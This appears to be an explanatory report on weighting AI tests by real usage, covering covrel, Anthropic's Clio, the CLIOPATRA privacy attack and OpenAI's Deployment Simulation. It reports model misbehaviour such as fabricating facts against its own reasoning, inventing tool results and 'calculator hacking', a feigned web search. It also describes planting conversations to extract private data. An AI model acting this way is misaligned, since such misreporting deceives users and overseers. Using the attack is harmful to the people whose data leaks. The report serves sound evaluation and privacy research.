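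| Tests | Average failure rate, operational | Average failure rate, fault-finding | Programs with a large fault, operational | Programs with a large fault, fault-finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.236% | 0.236% | 65% | 65% |
| 8,192 | 0.031% | 0.078% | almost none | 29% |
| 16,384 | 0.026% | 0.026% | almost none | 10.5% |
| 32,768 | 0.019% | 0.003% | almost none | 1.2% |

At 16,384 tests, the two methods have the same average failure rate. But about one in ten of the programs that went through fault-finding testing still has a large fault and fails about as often as the average program did before testing. That risk matters to a company that ships only one program. Even at 32,768 tests, when fault-finding testing has by far the better average, 1.2% of the programs tested this way still have such a fault.

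Pizza and Strigini then considered an ideal fault-finding tester, who knows where all 52 possible faults would be and needs only one test for each. The tester doesn't know which faults are present or how large they are. After 40 tests, the average failure rate is again the same for both methods, at 2.3%, but 21% of the programs tested by the ideal tester still have at least one large fault, compared with 3.5% after operational testing. After 52 tests, the ideal tester has removed every fault, which operational testing can never guarantee.

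The risk of a bad program is greater if large faults come in clusters, for example because a programmer who misunderstands one requirement makes several related mistakes. In an extreme case, one program in ten has all ten large faults and the rest have none. After 16,384 fault-finding tests, 3% of programs have a failure rate of at least 0.4%, compared with 0.5% of programs when faults occur independently. After operational testing, the share of such programs is negligible in both cases.

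Pizza and Strigini offer their conclusions as conjectures because they are based on a few numerical examples. They expect operational testing to be better at weeding out very unreliable programs unless the fault-finding method is better at finding every possible fault. Their models leave out costs, which they think would favour operational testing further, since a team can automate more of it and has fewer faults to repair to reach the same failure rate.

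### Combining the two

Operational testing first removes the faults that cause failures most often, then slows down because the remaining faults rarely show up in use. Testers call this saturation. A team could start with tests that follow the profile and later turn to tests that look for rare faults, but it wouldn't know when to switch, because the right time depends on faults it hasn't found.

In 2016 Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo published RELAI, a technique meant to both improve and measure a program's reliability. It runs tests in rounds and uses the results so far to decide how many tests each type of input gets next. Pietrantuono and Russo then worked with two colleagues on covrel, which adds information about the code. *Adaptive Coverage and Operational Profile-based Testing for Reliability Improvement* (Bertolino, Miranda and colleagues, 2017) describes how covrel chooses tests.

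Covrel begins with a small round of tests in the profile's proportions. It then multiplies each type's share of use by the failure rate seen in testing, which gives that type's contribution to the failures so far. In the next round it shifts tests towards types that have contributed little. Suppose that in the shop example delivery questions have contributed 80% of the failures so far, returns 20% and disputed charges none. With the setting that Bertolino and colleagues used, each type's new score is half its old weight plus half of one minus its contribution:

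- delivery: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.500
- returns: 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.495
- disputed charges: 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.505

Dividing by the total of 1.5 gives 33%, 33% and 34%, so after one round covrel would split the next tests almost equally. Bertolino and colleagues describe this step as a form of importance sampling, but covrel uses it to decide where to test next and doesn't reweight the results to estimate a failure rate.

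Within each type, covrel picks the tests that run the parts of the code least used by earlier tests. A part in the least-used third counts ten times as much as one in the middle third and a hundred times as much as one in the most-used third.

Bertolino and colleagues tried it on 18 versions of four C programs, the text and file utilities Grep, Gzip, Sed and Flex. The programs came from a public collection that includes faults planted by researchers and test suites of 214 to 809 cases. The suites could detect 113 of the 206 planted faults. The team sorted each program's tests by function into three to six types. They then built scenarios, each combining a program version, one of three measures of code coverage, and either all the detectable faults or only the harder ones. They generated 50 random profiles for each of the 96 usable scenarios.

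Bertolino and colleagues counted how many tests each method needed to find every detectable fault. In 77 of the 96 scenarios, covrel won more of the 50 runs against operational testing than it lost. On average, it won about 35 runs in 50 and lost 14. It did consistently badly on a few versions, such as the third version of Flex, where operational testing won 128 of 150 runs. They suspect that covrel handles some kinds of fault poorly, but they don't know which.

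Finding every fault is an odd target for a method that aims to make software reliable, because it gives the rarest fault as much importance as the most common one. Adams's data are a reason not to count faults that way. Bertolino and colleagues therefore also compared failure rates after 10%, 50% and 90% of the tests that the faster method needed to find every fault. Covrel's failure rate was lower on average each time, but the difference was statistically significant only at the 50% point. Most of its clear advantage came in the last tenth of the tests, when only the hardest faults were left, so a team that has to stop early would gain less than the headline figure suggests.

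They also compared covrel with a common method that ignores use and picks the tests that cover the most code. Covrel needed fewer tests in 46 of 54 comparisons, and in 12 of them the coverage method never found all the faults. One exception was the fourth version of Flex, for which the coverage method needed 4 tests and covrel needed between 96 and 257.

The faults and profiles in these experiments were artificial, so the results may not hold for real ones. Bertolino, Miranda and colleagues later extended the method to generate new tests as well. In *Adaptive Test Case Allocation, Selection and Generation*, they report that it generally outperformed operational testing on 16 of the same versions, particularly for hard-to-detect faults. They point out that recording which code runs can slow a program by 10% to 30%. With a 10% slowdown, the method must save more than a tenth of the tests to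 be worth using.

A chatbot's testers could use covrel's first step, moving tests between types of request as results come in. The second step is harder to apply, because a language model runs the same code for every request. The testers would need some other sign that they have neglected part of a type, such as combinations of language and topic that no earlier test has included.

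## Clio: turning private conversations into usage frequencies

Operational testing and covrel both start from a profile, so a chatbot's tester first has to find out how often people make each type of request. The company that runs the chatbot has this information in its usage logs, but they contain people's medical questions and business plans, and nobody could read millions of messages a day. Anthropic built a tool called Clio in which its chatbot, Claude, reads the conversations and analysts see only descriptions and totals for groups of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how the tool works.

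### How Clio sorts conversations

Clio takes a random sample of conversations and records several "facets" of each, such as the language, the number of turns and the user's request. An ordinary program counts the turns, and Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model, summarises the request in at most two sentences. A facet resembles what testers call an attribute, but a free-text summary has no fixed set of levels.

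Clio then groups the summaries. An embedding model turns each one into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm sorts the lists into k clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns each list to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. The analysts choose k, which can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values of k secret, because someone running a network of fake accounts could use them to work out how much traffic would go unnoticed.

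A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each cluster after reading 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside, so that it can describe what sets the cluster apart. One name is "Optimize and model transportation systems and traffic flow".

Finally, Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. It takes them in batches of about 40, proposes broader categories, removes duplicates and assigns each cluster to the category that fits best. It repeats this with the new categories until only the desired number remain at the top. The number of categories shrinks by roughly the same ratio at each level:

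ratio = (top-level categories / base clusters)^(1 / (levels − 1))

With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the ratio between successive levels is 0.01^(1/2) = 0.1, so the middle level has about 100 categories. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for reading the conversations.

### Four privacy filters

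Clio first instructs Haiku to leave names and other identifying details out of its summaries. It then drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so one person with hundreds of conversations can't form a cluster alone. Sonnet gets the same instruction when it names the clusters. Finally, a separate prompt has Claude score each name and description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that are too specific.

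Tamkin and colleagues checked the filters on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations could identify a person or a small group, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. No cluster description scored 3 or lower.

That is a small test, with only about 50 clusters if each held about 100 conversations, as in the cost estimate. By the rule of three, finding no private details in 50 clusters gives an upper bound of about 6% on the share of clusters that contain them. The prompt that scored the clusters is also Clio's last filter, so a kind of leak that it can't recognise would pass both the filter and the test. However, the prompt classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

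### How accurate the shares are

When Tamkin and colleagues compared 200 conversations with their summaries, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most mistakes came from long conversations about several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. A profile built from such summaries would undercount harmless requests that people add to a long conversation. The researchers also checked 5,904 assignments to clusters and found that about 3% of the conversations in each cluster didn't clearly belong there.

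Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole process on 19,476 conversations that Claude wrote in 15 languages on known topics. Clio clustered the conversations and assigned the clusters to 20 known categories. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. On a similar set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy was 84%. The researchers blame the drop partly on Claude's evasiveness, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations, and partly on overlap between the categories.

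In both tests, Clio had the list of correct categories. When it had to generate its own, it put many questions about geopolitics into a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology, which is too broad to be much use to a tester.

Errors of this size hardly affect common categories but can badly distort rare ones. If 6% of conversations land in the wrong category, spread evenly over the other 19, a category with a true share of 10% will appear to have 9.7%. One with a true share of 0.1% will appear to have 0.41%, because most of the conversations in it belong in larger categories. A tester should therefore read a sample from any rare category before relying on its share.

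### What people used Claude for

The main sample was one million conversations from Claude's Free and Pro plans, held between 17 and 24 October 2024. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at over 10% of conversations. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter account on the company's website, reports that education made up more than 7% and business strategy and operations nearly 6%. Clio also found thousands of small clusters on subjects such as dream interpretation and crossword hints.

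To compare languages, Anthropic used a second sample of about 2.3 million conversations and divided each language's share of a cluster by that language's share of all conversations. Japanese and Chinese speakers, for example, asked about elder care more often than their share of use would suggest. Economics, anime and manga were also more common in non-English conversations.

A tester can use these ratios to calculate how often two levels occur together:

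share of Spanish disputes = share of disputes × share of Spanish × ratio

For the shop's Spanish disputes, a ratio of nine gives 0.9% of requests instead of the 0.1% expected from multiplying the separate shares. Anthropic published its ratios only for a few striking clusters, so an outsider can't build a whole profile this way.

### From clusters to attributes and levels

A cluster usually mixes several attributes. One of Clio's clusters contains requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, which combines a task, a genre and a degree of harm. Two clusters may also describe the same behaviour. Tamkin and colleagues think of conversation types as a continuum. K-means divides this continuum into neighbourhoods, so the boundaries are partly arbitrary and may change with a new sample.

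A tester would do better to read the clusters for ideas, write down a fixed list of attributes and levels, and have a model classify every conversation against the list. Anthropic has since taken a similar approach in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) introduced "primitives", fixed questions that Claude answers about each transcript, covering skill, task complexity, the autonomy users give Claude, success, and whether the purpose is personal, educational or work.

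In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) added a classifier that sorts Claude's outputs into more than 30 kinds, and published how some of the attributes combine. For example, personal use was about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, or roughly 39% over a week if every day was equally busy.

| Output | Share of all conversations | Share of personal conversations | Personal conversations with this output, from separate shares | Personal conversations with this output, from joint data |
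| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents and reports | 15% | 6% | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| Explanations | 17% | 25% | 6.6% | 9.8% |

Multiplying the separate shares would lead to two and a half times as many tests of personal documents as needed, and about a third too few tests of personal explanations.

### Messages, conversations or users

Anthropic drew conversations at random for the main categories, but for the languages it drew Claude's replies at random and kept one per conversation. The second method favours long conversations. If Anthropic samples 1% of replies, a conversation with one reply has a 1% chance of selection and a conversation with ten has a 9.6% chance. Applying the language ratios to the main category shares therefore combines two different profiles.

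The choice can greatly change the test weights. For example, delivery questions to the shop's assistant might take one reply, returns three and disputed charges ten.

| Unit counted | Delivery | Returns | Disputed charges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Replies | 54% | 39% | 7% |

Either row can be a valid profile, provided the tester measures failures in the same unit. If the failure rates from the shop example (0.1%, 1% and 10%) apply to whole conversations, the conversation shares give the correct total of 0.37%. Combining those rates with the reply shares gives 1.12%, about three times the correct total. If the log records the number of turns, the tester can convert reply shares to conversation shares by dividing each type's share of replies by its average number of replies per conversation, then rescaling the results to 100%.

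Counting users gives a third answer. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a month from 4,000 customers, and 80 of those customers account for the 100 disputes. Then 1% of conversations are disputes, but 2% of customers have one. The share of customers is more useful for estimating how many people a fault could harm. Since one customer may make several types of request, these shares can add up to more than 100%, so the tester can't use them directly in the formula for the failure rate.

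Agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make it harder to choose what to count. In Anthropic's June data, a typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in the chat products, while a typical session that produced one in Claude Code, a programming agent, had a single human prompt. Counting user messages would give the chat conversation 13 times the weight for the same kind of output. But an agent may take many steps after one prompt, and any of them can go wrong, so testers may prefer to count sessions and record which step failed.

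### Rare situations and missing users

The minimum cluster size protects people with unusual problems but also hides those problems from the tester. Tamkin and colleagues don't give the minimum. If it were 50 conversations, a sample of a million would usually hide any situation rarer than one in 20,000.

K-means may hide such situations before the minimum applies. A situation that comes up once in 100,000 conversations appears in about ten of a million. With 5,000 clusters, the average cluster has 200 conversations, so those ten will probably end up inside a larger cluster whose name doesn't mention them. They still count towards the total, but the profile has no row for the situation, so Williams and Musa's rule that every operation gets at least one test doesn't cover it.

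People send ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that volume, a kind of message that makes up one in a million arrives about 2,500 times a day, but a sample of a million messages would contain about one.

Getting an average of 50 examples of a one-in-a-million conversation would require running Clio on 50 million conversations, which would cost about $24,000 at its 2024 prices. Screening the conversations first is cheaper. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations related to US politics, then ran Clio on those alone. If a topic makes up 0.1% of a million conversations, screening leaves about 1,000, which Clio can divide more finely.

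If 1,000 of a million conversations are relevant, a screener that wrongly keeps 1% of the rest adds nearly 10,000 irrelevant ones. Screening also finds only the subjects that someone thought to look for. Testers should add rare situations by hand from complaints and expert advice, and keep a row for "everything else" so that the listed types don't appear to cover all use.

Clio's published shares exclude business customers (the Team and Enterprise plans and companies that build Claude into their own software) and accounts for which Anthropic has agreed not to retain data. If a fraction x of all use is missing, and a type of use has share a of the recorded use and share b of the missing use, its true share is (1 − x)a + xb.

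How much this matters depends on how different the missing users are. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions in a study of research use. If data analysis made up 34% of the use in a company's log, and 48% of the use of a missing product that accounted for 40% of all use, its true share would be about 40%.

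People who opt out of data collection can bias a log in the same way. If 5% of use comes from them and they ask about a sensitive illness three times as often as everyone else, a recorded share of 1% corresponds to a true share of 1.1%. That error is small, but a problem that only those users mention would be missing from the profile.

The same EconoTimes article reports that the scientists Anthropic surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis. Even a perfect count of sessions wouldn't have shown how important the scientists considered each task.

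### Looking for misuse and for gaps in classifiers

Anthropic also runs a version of Clio for safety work, without the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check. According to Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, a small number of authorised staff can link this version's results to individual accounts.

This version revealed a cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Another cluster led to accounts that used the same complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and a third led to people reselling access to Claude.

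Activity like this also distorts a profile. If 2% of conversations come from a spam network, a tester who uses the log unfiltered will devote 2% of the tests to users the company is about to ban. Ordinary testing should leave those users out, and a separate profile can cover malicious use, as Poore and Trammell suggest.

Clio can also find types of conversation that a safety classifier handles badly. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. For each cluster, they compared the average score with the share of conversations that Anthropic's existing classifiers had flagged. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed were the ones to check for classifier errors.

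The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, probably because CVs contain personal information, and fighting statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in the cluster about the uncensored novel and only 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

Those percentages don't measure how often the classifiers failed, because some of the unflagged conversations may have been harmless and Claude may have refused the rest. The comparison also treats Claude's score as the correct answer. Claude's ranking of 200 conversations correlated at 0.84 with human reviewers' ranking, which is close enough for choosing clusters to check by hand. A tester could use the same method on a grader and have people recheck the grader's decisions in the clusters where it disagrees most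 with a second model.

Anthropic used Clio again after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. Such early monitoring gives the first real figures for a new function's profile. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for very rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

### An attack on Clio and a stricter alternative

Clio's filters have no mathematical guarantee of privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could extract a stranger's private details by planting conversations in the data. They attacked a copy of Clio on their own machines, using invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public dataset. The attacker knew the target's age, sex and one symptom. The attack recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the recovered details were almost always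 correct. Clio's automatic privacy check missed major leaks.

The attack worked on fewer conversations when the dataset was larger, and Anthropic's real samples are larger than the biggest test dataset, which had 100,000 conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and listed measures it was exploring, including better filtering and tighter access to Clio.

In August 2026 Anthropic began letting outside researchers run studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and reported that hired testers could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers didn't consider an attacker who learns a study's design from the researchers and plants conversations that match it.

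Kairouz also helped develop a competing method at Google, described in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the published results. Adding or removing a record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small extra probability δ. The analysts choose ε and δ, and smaller values protect people better.

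Urania groups the conversations with a differentially private clustering method, counts the keywords in each group, and adds random noise to the counts. A model then writes each group's description from the keywords that remain. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study of image generation, reports that evaluators preferred these descriptions to ones from a pipeline without differential privacy.

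Differential privacy also hides rare situations. In a simple version, each conversation adds 1 to the count of one category, and the analysts publish a category only if its noisy count exceeds this cutoff:

1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε

With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the cutoff is about 14 conversations. If the company splits the same ε equally between ten tables, each table gets ε = 0.1 and the cutoff rises above 130.

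Joint frequencies are affected most, because a table of language by topic has more cells than a list of languages and fewer conversations in each. *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer method, says that earlier work mostly published separate noisy counts for each attribute. A tester could learn from such counts what share of conversations are in Spanish and what share are about disputes, but not what share are both.

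### How far the usage studies agree

The largest comparison is OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which sorted messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans into topics. No one on the research team saw what users had written, according to the HBS AI Institute.

Even descriptions of this one study use different units. OpenAI reports 1.5 million conversations, whereas *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary, reports 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations.

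The table shows the leading categories in four sets of figures. The last set comes from El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* (2026), a newspaper article that used Anthropic's data for one country.

| Use studied | Unit | Leading categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, Free and Pro, October 2024 | Conversations | Web and mobile development over 10%, education over 7%, business nearly 6% |
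| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Messages | Practical guidance 28.3%, writing 28.1%, seeking information 21.3% |
| Claude chat and Cowork (an agent for general work), spring 2026 | Conversations | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% |
| Claude in Uruguay, June 2026 update | Conversations | Homework 7.7%, promotional writing 4.5%, front-end web development 4.2% |

Tutoring makes up about 10% of ChatGPT messages, close to education's share of Claude conversations in 2024. But programming is only about 4% of ChatGPT messages, while app development alone was over 10% of Claude conversations. Much of that gap is probably because the two products have different users.

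Other gaps arise because the studies define their categories differently. "Guidance" is a topic in OpenAI's study and a kind of output in Anthropic's, so OpenAI's 28.3% and Anthropic's 11% don't measure the same thing. The first Economic Index paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (2025), used Claude to screen for conversations that might involve an occupational task. Shares calculated after such a screen are percentages of only the conversations that passed it, so they can't go into the same profile as shares of all use.

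The share of use that the top categories cover also depends on how finely a study defines them. The top three cover nearly 80% of ChatGPT use, but the top ten cover only about 31% of Claude use in Uruguay. A tester who wrote cases only for those ten would leave more than two thirds of conversations there untested.

Shares also change over time. During the OpenAI study, writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages and seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. A suite with the old weights would have 50% more writing tests than it should.

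*Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (The Decoder, 2026), a news report on Claude data from February 2026, also describes use as spreading out. For that edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled only one week, 5 to 12 February, and a single week can be unusual. In the June data, which Anthropic collected continuously, tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

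Because of these differences, neither another company's usage shares nor public logs are a good substitute for a tester's own logs. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on two public chat collections and found that WildChat had many requests to write prompts for an image generator, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test the model's limits. A company with its own logs can also replay a random sample of real conversations with a new model, as OpenAI has done, and estimate an overall failure rate without first choosing categories.

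## OpenAI's Deployment Simulation: replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a way to estimate, before a new model is released, how often it will misbehave. The company takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compares the method's forecasts with what several models did after release.

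### The five steps

1. The team samples users' messages from recent conversations with the old model, giving every message the same chance. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and discards the rest. The part it keeps is a conversation prefix.
2. The new model, known as the candidate, writes the next reply to each prefix in a copy of ChatGPT's normal environment.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
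4. The team adds any new kinds to its list and fixes a grader prompt for each. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

Uniform sampling includes each situation type in proportion to its use, so nobody has to list the types. If OpenAI's method were applied to the shop's assistant, a sample of 10,000 messages would contain roughly 5,400 about deliveries, 3,900 about returns and 700 about disputed charges. These counts reflect each type's share of replies, not of conversations. Dividing the number of flagged replies by 10,000 would give the weighted failure rate. The sample also includes requests that no tester thought of.

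The method produces only one rate for each kind of misbehaviour, so it doesn't show which requests cause the failures unless someone sorts the flagged conversations afterwards.

The candidate also writes only one reply in each conversation. The old model wrote the earlier ones, so the replay can't show how users would have responded if the candidate had written them. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found that this didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

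### The data and the categories

The study covers four releases of the GPT-5 series, all "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they reply.

| Model | Dates of the sampled conversations | Conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | about 200,000 |
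| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | about 700,000 |

That makes about 1.3 million conversations and three forecasts, for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The team made the first two retrospectively. The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers, temporary chats, OpenAI's own staff, the programming agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The rates therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

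The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment, extremism and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine include inventing tool results, claiming to work in the background and asking needless questions instead of doing the task. For GPT-5.4, the rates after release ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 flagged replies per 100,000. The most common was "fabricated facts", in which the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise.

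GPT-5 Thinking did the grading both before and after release, so the study tests how well the method forecasts what that grader will flag. The grader's mistakes affect both the forecast and the post-release figure used to check it. If it missed 40% of harassment, both figures would be 40% too low and would still agree.

### Challenging Prompts

OpenAI already had a test for unsafe content called Challenging Prompts, made up of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average use. GPT-5.4 produced harassment on 21% of the relevant prompts, more than 300 times its rate of 0.063% in real replies.

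Such a test could still be useful for forecasting if its scores rose and fell with the real rates. To find out, Williams and colleagues fitted a straight line for each category, relating the logarithm of the Challenging Prompts failure rate to the logarithm of the production rate for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's production rate from its Challenging Prompts failure rate.

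A single point can greatly change a line through three points. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent crime, so the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The observed rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

Other deliberately hard tests have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August system card for ChatGPT's updated default models, reports a test in which a simulated user pushes the model towards unsafe replies about self-harm. GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable replies 90.1% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm when it tested the new model with real users.

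### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

Nine of the content categories have Challenging Prompts, so the three releases give 27 cases for comparing the methods. The production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Most accounts of the study report these percentages, including The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction of large changes correctly 84% of the time.

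The methods differed in only five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of these were about extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change, which the team counted as a miss. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, Challenging Prompts was right in 9 and the simulation in 8.

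In 12 of the 27 published cases, the simulation predicted that a rate would change by a factor of 1.5, and the rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of them. This is probably a better guide to how far a developer should trust a forecast of a large change than the results for rates that did change that much, because a team can't identify those rates before release.

### The three registered hypotheses

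The team registered three hypotheses publicly before it looked at GPT-5.4's production data:

- The simulation forecasts rates more accurately than assuming that they stay the same as for the previous model.
- It forecasts them more accurately than Challenging Prompts.
- ChatGPT traffic contains no new kind of misaligned behaviour more common than about 0.003%.

For the first two, the team scored each forecast p against the number of flagged replies K among N sampled replies:

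score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better, and a forecast equal to the observed rate gets the lowest possible score. The team averaged the scores over the categories, and common categories influence that average most. The simulation forecast 127.2 fabricated facts per 100,000 when the observed rate was 322.3, which is 2.5 times too low. That error added more to its average score than its largest relative error, a forecast 21 times too low for a rarer behaviour.

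To get a p-value, the team calculated how often chance would produce an average at least this favourable to the simulation if the two methods were equally accurate. In that case, the difference in each category could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Nine categories give 512 combinations of signs, and the final p-value of 0.047 for the second hypothesis means that 24 of them were at least as favourable to the simulation as the real one.

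The team calculated the results three times.

| Version | Simulation better than unchanged rates | p | Simulation better than Challenging Prompts | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts of 6 March 2026 | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 categories | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, after improvements to the simulation | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After correcting errors | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

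The team froze the April forecasts before anyone on it looked at the outcomes on 21 April, so the outcomes couldn't have influenced them. But these forecasts came after the release of GPT-5.4, so they weren't available when OpenAI decided to release it. The March forecasts were available then, but they didn't show a significant advantage over either alternative.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. It had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts estimates, and the correct ones were better. It had also miscopied one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 fabricated facts per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This second error made the "unchanged" guess look much worse than it was, and recalculating the scores shows that it accounts for nearly all of the change from p = 0.20 to p = 0.66.

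Both corrections went against the team's own method, which makes it easier to believe they were honest. But a confirmatory test requires researchers to settle the analysis before they see the results, so Williams and colleagues say the 0.047 shouldn't count as confirmation of the second hypothesis. The first hypothesis has no support.

The simple guess that rates would stay the same did well because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's. In those categories, any bias in the simulation made its forecast worse than that guess. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

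The study reports a correlation of 0.91 (on a logarithmic scale) between forecast and observed rates across all three releases. But some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others, so even a crude forecast can rank them well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation's forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

The forecasts were often close in absolute terms. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically get a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

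### The worst forecast

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled.

Bad luck in sampling can't explain this. In 200,000 replayed conversations, 1.7 per 100,000 is three or four cases and 35.2 is about 70.

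There are two other possible causes. GPT-5.4's users may have asked for different things than GPT-5.2's users did, or the replay may not have reproduced the conditions in ChatGPT. To separate them, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations. Then the error splits into two factors:

forecast / observed rate = (replay on GPT-5.2's prefixes / replay on GPT-5.4's prefixes) × (replay on GPT-5.4's prefixes / observed rate)

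The first factor measures the effect of the changed user mix, because only the prefixes differ and the model and environment are the same. The second measures how faithful the replay is, because the prefixes are the same. The two can partly cancel if one is too high and the other too low.

Williams and colleagues found that with a perfectly faithful replay, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The replay environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator hacking error (21 divided by 2.5). The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replay generated replies with different software from that used to serve real users, and say they have since fixed this.

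Other differences are harder to remove. OpenAI deletes identifying details before replaying a conversation, and it suspects in its GPT-5.5 report that these deletions cause the grader to flag fabricated facts where there are none. A web search run weeks later may also return different pages.

The mix of requests, which an operational profile is meant to get right, contributed less to the worst errors than the conditions under which the model answered.

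### Comparing one simulation with another

If the replay distorts the old and new models' rates by the same factor, dividing one simulated rate by the other cancels that factor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) therefore compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5.

The earlier study's figures show how much this might help. The fifth column below multiplies GPT-5.2's observed rate by the simulated change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

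| Category | GPT-5.2 observed | GPT-5.2 simulated | GPT-5.4 simulated | GPT-5.4 adjusted forecast | GPT-5.4 observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 54.4 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 14.3 | 25.1 | 31.2 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 100.3 | 92.1 | 81.5 | 110.2 |
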